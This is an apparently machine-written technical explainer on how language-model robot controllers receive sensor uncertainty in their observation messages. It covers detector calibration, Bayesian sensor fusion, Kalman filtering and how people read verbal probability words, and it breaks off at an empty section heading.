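# How to express observation uncertainty to language models that act in the world

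## How sensor readings become text for a language-model controller

A language-model controller is a language model that chooses the next action of a robot, vehicle or other agent based on a text description of its situation, sometimes with images. Usually, other software processes the raw sensor signals, such as camera frames and laser ranges, decides which objects are present and where, and writes the result into the model's prompt as text called the observation message. Sensors and detectors make mistakes, so some of the message will be wrong, and the controller can allow for these errors only to the extent that the message or an attached image helps it judge what might be wrong.

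*A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (Hunt, Ramchurn and Soorati, 2024) described a pattern that several groups had already adopted, in which software names the objects and features in view, a language model chooses one of them, and other models carry out the movement. *Large language model-based task planning for service robots* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found much the same pattern in household robots, with sound and video among the inputs. By July 2026, language models were controlling quite varied robots. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a test series at the AI company Anthropic, gave them control of a simulated humanoid, a robotic arm and a real four-legged Unitree Go2, among others.

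*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a coding agent can read the exact and complete contents of the files it works on. But a robot sees only part of a room at any moment, so some part of its system has to piece together the rest and remember it.

### From sensor to action

A camera measures the light that falls on each pixel, and a lidar measures distance by timing how long a laser pulse takes to return from a surface. A detector, usually a neural network, turns these measurements into candidate objects, each with a label, a box around it and a confidence score. The score, usually between 0 and 1, rises with the strength of the evidence for the label, but it can't be read as a probability unless someone has checked that, for example, 60% of detections scored 0.6 are correct.

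Designers then discard detections with low confidence scores. *Vision-Language Grounded Semantic Navigation for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026) describes a simulated robot whose detector, Grounding DINO, looks for objects that match a text description. The software drops every box that scores under 0.28, a threshold its designers found by trial and error. In *CuriousBot*, Wang, Fermoselle and colleagues (2026) use a four-legged Spot robot that opens cabinets and pushes chairs aside to see what they hide. They use a different detector and keep every box that scores above 0.1. The two thresholds aren't directly comparable because each detector has its own scale. But both systems turn the score into a yes-or-no decision before any language model is involved, so the model gets no information about a possible person whose box scored just below the threshold.

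The surviving detections go to a tracker or a mapping module, which determines whether the chair in this frame is the same chair as in the last one. CuriousBot compares the 3D points of each new detection with those of known objects that have the same label. It computes intersection over union, the volume two shapes share divided by the volume they cover together, and treats a detection that scores below 0.15 as a new object. A matching error merges two objects into one or lists one object twice.

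Software then turns the object list into text and puts it in the prompt with the user's instruction and the list of permitted actions. The language model replies with an action, normally a call to a named function such as `navigate_to` with an object's name as its argument, and conventional motion software moves the motors. The outcome comes back as text, and the cycle repeats. Wang and colleagues' system Thea, which runs on three real robots, allows exactly one call per cycle because the consequences of a physical action are hard to predict and the next decision should be based on what happened.

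### Acting on a belief

Robotics has a standard description of this predicament, the partially observable decision problem. The true state of the world includes the robot's own position, the contents of closed drawers and the person behind the door, and the robot has no direct access to it. It has observations, which depend on the state imperfectly. So it acts on a belief, which is a probability for each state the world might be in. *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (2026) gives the usual definition, which in slightly simplified notation is

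b(s) = P(s | all observations so far, all actions so far).

The prior is the robot's belief before a new observation, and the posterior is its belief after taking that observation into account. In this framework, a policy maps beliefs to actions. Two robots with identical camera frames can therefore act differently and both be right, if one had better reason beforehand to expect someone in the way.

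A belief can represent distinctions that a list of detections cannot. In *Selective Commitment for Language-Guided Object Retrieval under Partial Observability* (2026), a robot looks for a target that may be inside or outside a container. Its hypotheses pair each tracked object with "inside" or "outside". Two further hypotheses are that the target is present but not yet seen, and that it is absent. The probabilities of all the hypotheses sum to 1. A detector would return nothing whether the target was unseen or absent, but the robot has reason to lift the cover or change its viewpoint in the first case and to stop in the second.

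A controller cannot keep an exact belief about most real rooms, because the state space is continuous and the objects can be anything that language can name. *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* uses an approximation for this reason. *Follow the Signs* (2026), on robots that navigate by door numbers and signposts, replaces the explicit probability model with a compact, "belief-like" representation for a language model to reason over. Many language-model controllers hold no belief outside the text in their context window, so the closest thing they have is the observation message and the history of earlier ones. If the message contains only flat facts, it amounts to a belief in which every probability is 0 or 1. The model may still have learned that detectors err in general, but it cannot tell which line to doubt.

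### What published systems put in the prompt

Many later systems use formats like the one in *ConceptGraphs* (Gu, Kuwajerwala and colleagues, 2023), which builds a scene graph, a list of objects with their positions and relations, and gives it to GPT-4 as structured text with one entry per object. *SafePath* (Doula, Mühlhäuser and Sanchez Guinea, 2025) does something similar for driving, using recorded city traffic and a highway simulator. One language model proposes paths and a second chooses among them, with a statistical filter applied to its answer. *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (Lima, Vinci and colleagues, 2026) connects OpenAI's o3 model to a real indoor robot with an arm and to a simulated farm robot. These three formats and those of CuriousBot and Thea differ considerably in how much uncertainty reaches the language model.

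| System | What the controller reads about an object | Doubt that survives |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptGraphs, Gu and colleagues | Number, box size, box centre, short tag, caption | A general note that tags are sometimes inaccurate |
| SafePath, Doula and colleagues | Type, coordinates, predicted coordinates | "Unknown location" for some predicted movements |
| CuriousBot, Wang and colleagues | Name, number, place in the graph, related actions | A label on objects that block the view of unexplored space |
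| Thea, Wang and colleagues | Name, position, confidence, freshness | Confidence, and the age of the sighting |
| Mobipick and Valdemar, Lima and colleagues | Facts such as `on(object, table_1)` | A general warning that the facts can go out of date |

Of the three systems from 2026, Thea keeps a measure of doubt for each object, CuriousBot keeps one kind of doubt, and the robots of Lima and colleagues get yes-or-no facts plus advice. A message can lose four kinds of doubt: whether an object exists, where it is, whether any sensor observed the place in question, and whether the sensors agree.

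### Whether the object is there

ConceptGraphs is the clearest example of losing uncertainty about whether objects exist and what they are, because its designers measured the errors. Human raters judged the captions in seven scanned rooms and found that, on average, 71% were right. GPT-4 therefore received a list in which nearly three in ten entries had a wrong description, and nothing marked which ones. The mapping software had relevant evidence, such as the number of detections it had merged into each object, but the text format has no field for it. Sometimes a caption preserves doubt by accident. In the sample that Gu and colleagues print, one entry is tagged simply "vase", while its caption reads "a white, floral-patterned vase (or possibly a ceramic bowl)".

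Lima and colleagues move furthest from numbers. Their software turns perception into predicates, statements that are either in the list or not, and the farm robot's battery charge becomes "okay", "low" or "critical". This keeps the facts short and easy for a person to check, and they describe the abstraction as intentionally simple and replaceable. But one of the prompt's rules of thumb is to prefer gathering more information when uncertainty is high, and the state description contains no quantity from which the controller could tell whether it is high.

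Thea includes the missing confidence field. Before each decision, its software writes a brief that lists every known object with its position, confidence and freshness. In the published example, however, the cup and the laptop both have a confidence of 1. Two entries are too few to establish what values are typical, but a field that nearly always contained 1 would be no more useful than no field. After a grasp, a separate model assesses from the camera images whether it worked. If the model classifies the grasp as successful, the scene graph changes to show that the robot now holds the bottle and the bottle is no longer on the table, and these facts also reach the brief. In a test on 90 moments from real robot runs, the model misclassified 6.7% of failures and 13.3% of unfinished actions as successes. Such an error would enter the graph as an ordinary fact.

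Systems often already have the data needed to express uncertainty better. *Concurrent Semantic Search and Mission Execution for LTL Missions in Unknown Environments* (Salanova, Morilla and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores a confidence and a count of sightings for every object in simulated homes, and a single weak detection barely raises the priority of a place to search. The system passes these numbers to a numerical planner, and no language model reads them as text. When two sightings merge, the software keeps the higher confidence, so a doubtful second look can never lower it.

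### Where it is, and whether anything looked

The formats handle uncertainty about position worst. A typical line in SafePath's prompt puts a car at (6.25, 6.21), moving to (8.39, 5.22). The first pair is where perception places the car now and the second is a forecast, which is surely less reliable, yet both are given to the centimetre and nothing in the notation distinguishes them. One bicycle in the same prompt is "moving to unknown location", so the format can express doubt in words, but it has no way to state an error of half a metre. Thea's brief is just as precise, placing the cup at (3.91, -0.18, 1.08), although Wang and colleagues themselves call the positions coarse.

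Named places avoid the false precision. The farm robot's software, for example, reports the nearest known location, or "unknown" when the robot is outside the mapped area. A description like "on table 1" can be true even when the estimated position is some way off. But a controller told only that a box is on the table has no basis for judging clearances, such as whether a second box will fit beside it.

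Doubt about coverage arises from what the message omits. If the list of detections includes no person, the detector may have examined the doorway and found nobody, or the camera may have been pointing elsewhere. The simulated robot in *Vision-Language Grounded Semantic Navigation for Autonomous Mobile Robots* runs its detector only after travelling more than 1.5 metres since the last run, so the detector may never process some of what the robot passes.

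CuriousBot deals with this best. Its software divides the room into small cubes and labels each one as free, outside the room, never observed, or hidden behind a visible surface. In the text, a closed cabinet with a large hidden region inside has the tag "[obstruction]" after its name until the robot has explored it. The robot completed 82% of 50 trials, against 32% for GPT-4o working from camera images, but the two set-ups differed in far more than the tag. Other designs keep part of this information. The drone prompt in *Spatial-Semantic Reasoning using Large Language Models for Efficient UAV Search Operations* (2026) lists the regions the drone has already scanned, but it gives objects' coordinates without any confidence. *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (2026) separately lists objects that have left the view, each with its last known region and the time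 since it was last seen. An object that the cameras have never seen has no entry, so the planner cannot tell from the list that something might be missing.

Thea relies on the model to interpret an empty lookup correctly. Wang and colleagues report that the model treats an empty result as "absence of evidence, not absence of the object" and takes a fresh look or opens a likely container. This is the right rule, and it would be easier to follow if the message recorded which places the robot had inspected.

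### Whether the sensors agree

None of the five formats has a field for disagreement between sensors. When sources conflict, the software resolves the conflict before it writes the text. ConceptGraphs collects up to ten captions of an object from different views and asks GPT-4 to reduce them to one tag. GPT-4 is instructed to treat an object that several captions mention as "likely accurate" and to return the tag "invalid" if the captions are unrelated. However, all of the captions come from the same vision-language model. If it mislabels a shape from one angle, it may well mislabel it from the next, so agreement between captions can be weaker evidence than it appears.

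Thea comes closest to leaving conflicts between stored and current observations visible to the controller. It provides the stored scene graph and the current camera images together, with an instruction to use the latest images for what is visible nearby. If the graph has a cup on the table and the image shows a bare table, the model at least receives both.

These gaps probably exist partly because of the tasks researchers have set. The 2026 review *3D Scene Graphs* describes planning methods of this type as still "largely confined to static, fully observed scenes". In such scenes, facts stated without uncertainty are mostly true, so an uncertainty field would only take up room in the prompt.

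### An invented example: the doorway

In a hypothetical example with made-up numbers, a delivery robot approaches a doorway and has to decide whether to drive through. A person is standing there on 10% of passes, so the robot's prior probability for a person, before any sensor reading, is 10%.

The robot has two detectors. The camera detector reports a person on 80% of passes when somebody is in the doorway and on 5% when nobody is. The lidar detector reports a person on 90% of passes when somebody is there and on 10% when nobody is. Their errors are independent given the truth. Once we know whether a person is in the doorway, a mistake by one detector doesn't change the probability of a mistake by the other. Real sensors often break this assumption. Fog, for example, can degrade both at once.

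Suppose the camera detector reports a person and the lidar detector does not. If the software writes "Person in doorway" or "Doorway clear", it discards one of the two reports. Writing "Camera: person. Lidar: no person." keeps the disagreement, which none of the five published formats would do. But the controller can still only guess at the posterior unless the text also includes the prior and the four detection rates.

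## Calibration and sensor fusion before the message is written

Computing the posterior probability that a person is in the doorway takes only a few multiplications, which ordinary software can do before it writes the observation message. The calculation needs detection rates, but most detectors supply confidence scores instead. Calibration replaces each score with the measured frequency of correct detections at that score. Sensor fusion then combines the reports of several sensors into one estimate.

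### Where the score comes from

In a typical detector, the last layer of a neural network produces a logit for each candidate box and class. A logit can be any positive or negative number, and the sigmoid function

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. Training raises the result for correct boxes and lowers it for wrong ones, so it looks like a probability. But a large network can fit its training images with scores far more extreme than its success on new images justifies.

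A further problem with detectors that search for whatever a text query names is that their score reflects how similar an image region is to the query, which depends on more than whether the object is there. Soon and Hsieh (2026), in *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, tested Grounding DINO, the detector that the simulated navigation robot uses with a threshold of 0.28. On everyday photographs, its average score was 0.18 for small objects and 0.52 for large ones, so the robot's threshold would probably discard a typical small object even if its box was correct. When Soon and Hsieh kept the image and box fixed but made the query less specific, for instance by changing "a dog" to "an object", the average score fell from 0.40 to 0.19. In *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026), the same object scored 0.78 under one prompt and 0.15 under another.

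A detector's confidence score may also fail to show whether the particular soup can a robot has to fetch is visible. In *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation*, He (2026) hid a named grocery item behind a growing wall of other groceries in simulation. The target was visible in every scene with three other items, but in only 12% of scenes with twelve. Grounding DINO's average confidence stayed near 0.40 throughout because it was detecting the neighbours. When the target was hidden, the score still passed the threshold in 91% of scenes, and none of the confident boxes under this heavy occlusion lay on the target. At best, calibration could turn that 0.40 into the probability that some such item is in view. A controller that receives the message "soup can, 0.40" could easily take the score to be about the can the user wants.

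### Measuring the error in the scores

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts detections into bins by score, finds the share of correct detections in each bin, and compares this share with the bin's average score. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of detections in each bin:

ECE = Σ (detections in bin / all detections) × |average score − share correct|

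Here is an invented example with 200 detections.

| Average score | Detections | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.60 | 60 | 27 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 0.90 | 40 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.040 |

The ECE is 0.085, an average error of 8.5 percentage points, but the highest scores, which a controller would rely on most, are 20 points too high.

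Real detectors can be about this far off. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov et al., 2026) reports errors on nuScenes, a collection of recorded city drives, of 8.6% for a detector that uses six cameras and 15.5% for one that uses lidar. Each figure is an average over several score thresholds and over object classes, with rare classes counting as much as cars.

The meaning of these percentages depends on what counts as a correct detection. Beemelmanns and colleagues followed the nuScenes rule, which accepts a detection if the centre of the predicted box is within 2 metres of the centre of the real object. A perfectly calibrated score of 0.8 would then mean an 80% chance of such an object within 2 metres of the stated position, which is of little help to a robot judging a doorway one metre wide. They also calculated a stricter version in which a detection gets less credit the further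 its centre is from the object's centre, with half credit at one metre. The camera detector's error rose to 27.2% and the lidar detector's to 17.4%. The camera detector is the worse of the two by this measure, which makes sense because cameras don't measure distance directly.

ECE also leaves out objects the detector missed, because they have no score to put in a bin. And a score can have a low ECE while carrying no information. If a person is in the doorway on 10% of passes, a device that always reports 0.1 is perfectly calibrated, but its score doesn't help tell which passes have a person in the doorway.

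### Correcting the scores

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a single number, the temperature, chosen so that scores fit the outcomes in a separate set of labelled examples. A temperature above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5. If every detection in the invented table has exactly the average score of its row, a temperature of 2 turns 0.90 into 0.75, much closer to the observed 0.70. But it also turns 0.30, which was right, into 0.40. The ECE rises only slightly, from 0.085 to 0.088.

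Platt scaling multiplies the logit by one number and adds another. If we multiply the logits in the table by 0.56 and subtract 0.38, the three scores become 0.30, 0.46 and 0.70, and the ECE drops to about 0.004. Isotonic regression is even more flexible because it can fit any curve from score to observed frequency that never goes down, but it needs more labelled data. In one of Beemelmanns and colleagues' set-ups, it had 1,364 adjustable values, compared with 20 for Platt scaling.

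They fitted each method on 40% of the validation data, then tested the fitted corrections on the rest and on versions of the data with ten kinds of artificial corruption. The figures below are percentages, for corrections fitted separately to each object class.

| Correction | Camera, normal data | Lidar, normal data | Camera, corrupted data | Lidar, corrupted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 15.5 | 13.0 | 22.5 |
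| Temperature scaling | 5.3 | 7.8 | 10.3 | 13.4 |
| Platt scaling | 4.0 | 2.3 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Isotonic regression | 3.0 | 1.9 | 7.4 | 7.1 |

Fitting each class separately worked much better than using a single temperature for all classes, which reduced the camera detector's error only to 7.9%. Calibration barely changed detection accuracy, because it adjusts the scores without finding new objects.

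### New weather, new places

The right-hand columns of the table show the main weakness of calibration. The corrections still help on corrupted data, but the error after isotonic regression more than doubles for the camera and nearly quadruples for lidar. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detection in unfamiliar conditions, explains that temperature scaling and similar methods assume the fitting examples come from the same distribution as the new cases. A robot breaks this assumption when it leaves the building where its detector was calibrated.

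The same thing happens when a vehicle changes city. Beemelmanns and colleagues trained and calibrated the camera detector on scenes from Boston and tested it in Singapore. The error was 10.1% without correction and 5.1% with isotonic regression. Adjusting the correction by an estimate of how closely each detected object resembles the training data reduced the error to 3.6%. On the corrupted data, the same adjustment reduced the camera's error with isotonic regression only from 7.4% to 7.2%. Calibrating each class separately seems to matter more than measuring resemblance to the training data, though that is still worth measuring.

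Weather and darkness affect the calibration of some detectors far more than others. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime driving scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The ECE of DETR, a transformer-based detector, rose from 0.44 in clear conditions to 0.58 at night. The ECE of Faster R-CNN, an older design, rose from 0.20 to 0.28 in rain. Three versions of YOLO, a family of fast detectors, stayed near 0.02 in all conditions.

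At night, the YOLO detectors lost more than half of their accuracy, and the smallest one found only 25% of the labelled people, compared with 45% in the clear scenes. Yet its ECE was slightly lower at night, possibly because most of the boxes in the calculation had scores near zero and were wrong, which counts as good calibration. A detector can therefore have a low ECE and still miss many people. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) draws a similar lesson from earlier work on fog, in which recalibration improved the scores but the detector still located objects less well.

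The position errors that some detectors report need calibration too. Beemelmanns and colleagues' detectors output a variance for each coordinate of a box. If these variances are calibrated, the true position should fall inside the 90% interval 90% of the time. On normal data, the average mismatch between intended and actual coverage for the object's centre was 4.4 percentage points for the camera and 4.7 for lidar. Rescaling the variances for each class reduced the mismatch to 1.7 and 1.5 points. On corrupted data, the mismatch after rescaling was 3.8 and 5.3 points, so a reported error of 0.1 metres may be accurate on a clear day but too small in snow.

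### When a vision-language model is the detector

Some robots get their object list from a vision-language model. In the simulated homes used by Salanova and colleagues, such a model names the objects in each image and gives an estimated confidence for each. The model generates that number as text, as it does the object's name, and nothing in the procedure ties the number to how often its identifications are correct.

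*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 and other language models of the time mostly stated confidences between 80% and 100% but were right much less often. Studies from 2026 look more closely at what makes the stated confidence change.

A model's stated confidence sometimes barely changes when its input gets worse. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, gave two small models photographs of food, with four possible answers each, and degraded the images with blur, compression, glare and low light. In severe low light, the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-2B fell from 99% to 22%, slightly worse than guessing. Its average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. The other model, SmolVLM, rarely gave a confidence score.

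Ferdous also recorded the probabilities that Qwen2-VL assigned to the words of its answer. In most conditions these separated right answers from wrong ones very well, so they contained useful information that the model's stated confidence left out. In severe low light, however, they became nearly useless too. Applying a temperature fitted on clean images made calibration worse there, raising the ECE from 0.650 to 0.756. Ferdous recommends checking the image quality before giving the picture to the model. The test used very small models, one prompt format and only about 100 images per condition, so it's unclear how much of this applies to the large models that many robots use.

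Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested whether a model's confidence depends on what it thinks it saw. Each model described an image, reasoned about it, answered a question and gave a confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers then swapped the description for a substantially different one and kept everything else. Qwen3-VL-4B's confidence barely changed in about 40% of cases.

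They repeated the test with a version trained by *VL-Calibration* (2026), which teaches a model to state separate confidence levels for what it sees and for its reasoning. The share of cases with almost no change rose to between 82% and 90%. A larger model trained in the same way had an ECE of only 0.081, so the usual measure did not reveal the problem. A model could reasonably ignore a bad description if it went back to the image, which had not changed. It is harder to defend the model becoming more confident when everything it had written, including its reasoning, was hidden.

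The most worrying result for robots comes from tests without images. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and rate their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran measured how well the earlier confidence rating predicted this choice, and how well it predicted whether the answer was right. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one or, for the model's choice, that a randomly chosen answer it gave has a higher rating than a randomly chosen one it withheld. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

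In four models that answer without step-by-step reasoning, confidence stated as a number predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.68. It typically predicted the model's own choice better, by a median of 0.20. The calibrated probabilities of the answer words predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, and their gap between choice and correctness was only 0.02. Kumaran then removed the part of the stated confidence that the word probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the choice but was nearly useless for predicting correctness. Four reasoning models also showed a gap between choice and correctness.

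If this carries over to images, the 95% in a perception model's "doorway clear, 95%" may reflect how likely the model is to stick to its answer more than how likely the doorway is to be clear. Using that 95% to check the same model's decision to drive would then be a mistake.

Stated confidence still carries some information, though. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B produces it and found that the model assesses its answer as it finishes writing it, before anyone asks for a confidence rating. This assessment contains information beyond the word probabilities. On factual questions, the model's ECE was 0.12 and its AUROC 0.71. This is compatible with the previous finding, since a model can assess its answer and its readiness to commit can still affect the number it states.

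A designer can treat the model's stated confidence like any other uncalibrated score and compare it with the truth on images from the robot's own surroundings. If the number hardly varies, dropping it and keeping the label is probably better. The designer can still use the test images to measure how often the model reports a person when one is present and how often it reports one when nobody is there. The next calculation uses both rates.

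### Combining yes-or-no reports

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. If we write Bayes' rule once for "person" and once for "no person" and divide one by the other, the overall probability of the report cancels out:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(report | person) / P(report | no person)

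The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. In the doorway example, the camera detector reports a person 80% of the time when one is there and 5% of the time when no one is, so the ratio is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/9 by 16 gives odds of 16/9. Dividing these odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 0.64. The report is strong evidence, but people are uncommon in this doorway, so more than a third of such reports are false alarms.

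If the lidar detector also reports a person, its ratio is 0.90 / 0.10 = 9. Because the two detectors' errors are independent given the truth, the ratios multiply:

1/9 × 16 × 9 = 16, a probability of 16/17 = 0.94.

In the case left open earlier, the camera reported a person and the lidar detector did not. The lidar detector reports nothing on 10% of passes with a person and on 90% of passes without one, so the likelihood ratio for no report is 1/9. The odds become 16/81, a probability of 0.16. That is above the prior of 0.10 but well below the 0.64 from the camera alone.

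Many detectors supply calibrated probabilities instead of detection rates, and these are easy to combine wrongly. The camera's report alone gives 0.64, and the lidar detector's alone gives 0.50. Averaging them gives 0.57. Keeping the higher value, as Salanova and colleagues' software does, gives 0.64. Multiplying the odds also gives 0.64, which is too low because both probabilities already include the 10% prior, so the product counts it twice. Dividing that product once by the prior odds corrects this and gives 0.94 again.

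Calibration can also fail when the prior changes. Suppose the robot moves to a quiet corridor where somebody stands in the doorway on 1% of passes. The camera detector works as before, with a likelihood ratio of 16, but a report of "person" now implies a probability of only 0.14. If the software still translates "person" into 0.64, it will be badly wrong. A likelihood ratio is more likely than a calibrated probability to remain accurate after such a change, provided that the people and viewing conditions are similar in both places.

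Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. If a second detector examines the same camera image and has the same error rates, treating its agreement as independent evidence raises the probability from 0.64 to 0.97. But if it always repeats the first detector's answer, it adds no information, and the probability should stay at 0.64. In general, the likelihood ratio for the second report should be calculated given the first report. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) uses reports with a known degree of dependence to test whether language models avoid counting the same evidence twice.

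### Combining measurements

For a distance or a position, inverse-variance weighting is the equivalent of multiplying likelihood ratios. Each measurement gets a weight of 1 divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation). The fused value is the weighted average, and its variance is 1 divided by the sum of the weights.

Suppose a camera estimates that a box is 4.2 metres away, with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres, while lidar measures 4.0 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1. The weights are 1 / 0.16 = 6.25 and 1 / 0.01 = 100. The fused distance is

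(6.25 × 4.2 + 100 × 4.0) / 106.25 = 4.01 metres,

and its standard deviation is √(1 / 106.25) = 0.097 metres. The camera has improved the lidar measurement very slightly.

A plain average would give 4.1 metres with a standard deviation of 0.21, about twice the error of lidar alone. Salanova and colleagues' software averages the positions of repeated sightings because it has no variances with which to weight them. In *Probabilistic Scene Graphs*, Ali, Antonazzi and colleagues (2026) observe that existing scene graphs generally have a similar limitation. They store a single position and size for each object, so a later observation merges with an entry that looks well established even if it came from one poor glimpse. Their own system stores a covariance for each object and weights new observations by the evidence behind them. It processes data as fast as the sensors supply it, so tracking uncertainty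 needn't slow a robot down.

The formula assumes independent errors and correct standard deviations. If the lidar's real standard deviation were 0.3 metres, the software would still report a standard deviation of 0.097 for the fused distance, when the real one would be 0.28. The formula also doesn't check whether the measurements are compatible. If the camera had estimated 6.0 metres, the fused distance would be 4.12 metres, still with a standard deviation of 0.097. These two sensors should almost never differ by 2 metres by chance, but the fused result doesn't show the disagreement, so robots need a separate test for it.

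### Adding movement

A robot and the objects around it move between measurements. The Kalman filter handles this by alternately predicting how the situation has changed, which adds uncertainty, and updating the prediction with a new measurement, which removes some.

Continue with the box at 4.01 metres. The robot drives one metre towards it, and wheel slip gives that movement a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The predicted distance is 3.01 metres. The variances add up, 0.0094 + 0.0100 = 0.0194, so the standard deviation grows from 0.097 to 0.139 metres. Lidar now measures 3.10 metres, again with a standard deviation of 0.1. The filter computes a gain, the fraction of the difference between measurement and prediction that it will accept:

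K = 0.0194 / (0.0194 + 0.0100) = 0.66

The new distance is 3.01 + 0.66 × (3.10 − 3.01) = 3.07 metres. The new variance is (1 − 0.66) × 0.0194 = 0.0066, which gives a standard deviation of 0.081 metres. The update is inverse-variance weighting again, with the prediction treated as one of the two measurements.

With several quantities at once, such as a robot's position and heading, matrices take the place of single variances. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the version that robots commonly use, the extended Kalman filter. In slightly simplified notation, the prediction is

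x′ = f(x, u), P′ = F P Fᵀ + Q

and the update is

K = P′ Hᵀ (H P′ Hᵀ + R)⁻¹

x_new = x′ + K (z − h(x′)), P_new = (I − K H) P′.

Here x is the estimated state, P is its covariance and u is the robot's action. The function f predicts the next state, and h predicts the sensor's measurement in that state. F and H contain the slopes of these functions at the current estimate, Q and R are the covariances of the errors in movement and measurement, z is the actual measurement, and I is the identity matrix.

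Gammelli and colleagues warn that the filter's result depends on realistic values for Q and R, and that the filter can diverge from the truth if the functions curve strongly over the region where the robot might be. The filter also represents the belief as a single bell-shaped distribution. If a robot could be in either of two identical corridors, that distribution is centred somewhere between them, perhaps inside a wall. A particle filter avoids this by using many sample positions, which can form two separate clusters, but it needs more computation. A message based on a particle filter could list both corridors, while one based on a Kalman filter would give a single position and a large error.

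### When errors may be shared

Two estimates often share a source of error of unknown size. A robot that uses its estimated position to place both camera and lidar detections on its map will shift them together if that position is wrong. Two robots that exchange estimates may each receive their own information back. In such cases, inverse-variance weighting would underestimate the combined error.

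Covariance intersection is a cautious alternative for these cases. For two estimates x₁ and x₂ with covariances P₁ and P₂, it computes

P⁻¹ = w P₁⁻¹ + (1 − w) P₂⁻¹

x = P (w P₁⁻¹ x₁ + (1 − w) P₂⁻¹ x₂),

where w is between 0 and 1. Software usually picks the w that makes the resulting covariance smallest, for example by its trace or determinant. The two weights sum to 1, whereas inverse-variance weighting counts both estimates in full. If neither original covariance understates its error, the result doesn't either, whatever the correlation.

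When both sensors measure a single distance, covariance intersection gains nothing from the second one. In the range example, it puts all the weight on lidar and returns 4.0 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1. It is more useful when each sensor is more precise in a different direction. Suppose one sensor locates a box with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres from left to right and 0.4 metres in depth, and another has the reverse. If their errors were independent, fusion would give a standard deviation of 0.097 metres in both directions. Covariance intersection gives 0.137, which is larger but safe if the errors are shared. When the correlation is known, a filter that includes it will generally do better.

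### Which sums to leave to the software

These calculations need only a few lines of code. The code always gives the same answer for the same inputs, and an engineer can check it. So it makes sense for software to calibrate the scores, apply the prior, combine the reports and track movement before the language-model controller reads anything. If a robot has a working filter, there is little reason to rely on the language model for these calculations, even if it can do them.

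If the filter gives a probability of 0.16 that somebody is in the doorway, the robot still has to decide whether to drive, wait or look again. The right choice depends on how fast the robot moves, what it is carrying, how urgent the delivery is and what the user has asked for. Much of this reaches the robot as language, and a language model is well placed to interpret it, within whatever hard limits the designers set. The model is also well placed to judge whether "the can next to the sink" is the can that the detector found.

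A language model may also notice that the filter's assumptions no longer hold. If a sign says that a school group will arrive at noon, the 10% prior is too low for the next hour. It is probably safest for the model to request a different prior and let the software recalculate, because a model that adjusts the final probability by its own judgment could easily count the same evidence twice. Similarly, a filter with fixed detection rates uses the same rates in fog and sunshine, but a model that reads "dense fog" in a weather report could switch the filter to rates measured in fog, if they exist.

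## Words or numbers: how models read a stated probability

Suppose the software calculates a 0.16 probability that a person is in the doorway. It can write this in the observation message as "0.16", "16%", "4 in 25" or "unlikely". Researchers have studied how language models understand such statements, but almost entirely in text-only tasks. All the models in this section answered written questions, and none controlled a robot or took any other action.

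### How people read the words

A verbal probability expression is a word or phrase, such as "likely", used instead of a number. In 1964 Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, gave each of these expressions a percentage range so that readers of intelligence reports would understand them the same way. In his table, which *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) reproduces, "almost certain" means 93%, give or take 6, and "probable" means 75%, give or take 12. US intelligence analysts now use a similar scale from Intelligence Community Directive 203, which assigns 5–20% to "very unlikely", 20–45% to "unlikely" and 55–80% to "likely".

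People without such a table agree only roughly on what these expressions mean. In 1990 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz pooled 20 studies covering 52 expressions. They found broad agreement on most, but some people took "possible" to mean almost 0% and others about 50%. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how people and models express doubt, gives a range of 17% to 89% for "possible". It also describes studies in which people read the same expression as a higher probability when the event was common. They also did so when the consequences were severe, even if the events were equally common.

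*Words or Numbers?* (2025) found in an experiment that people made less rational decisions with verbal probabilities than with numerical ones, even after the analysis accounted for how accurately they had translated the words.

### How models read the words

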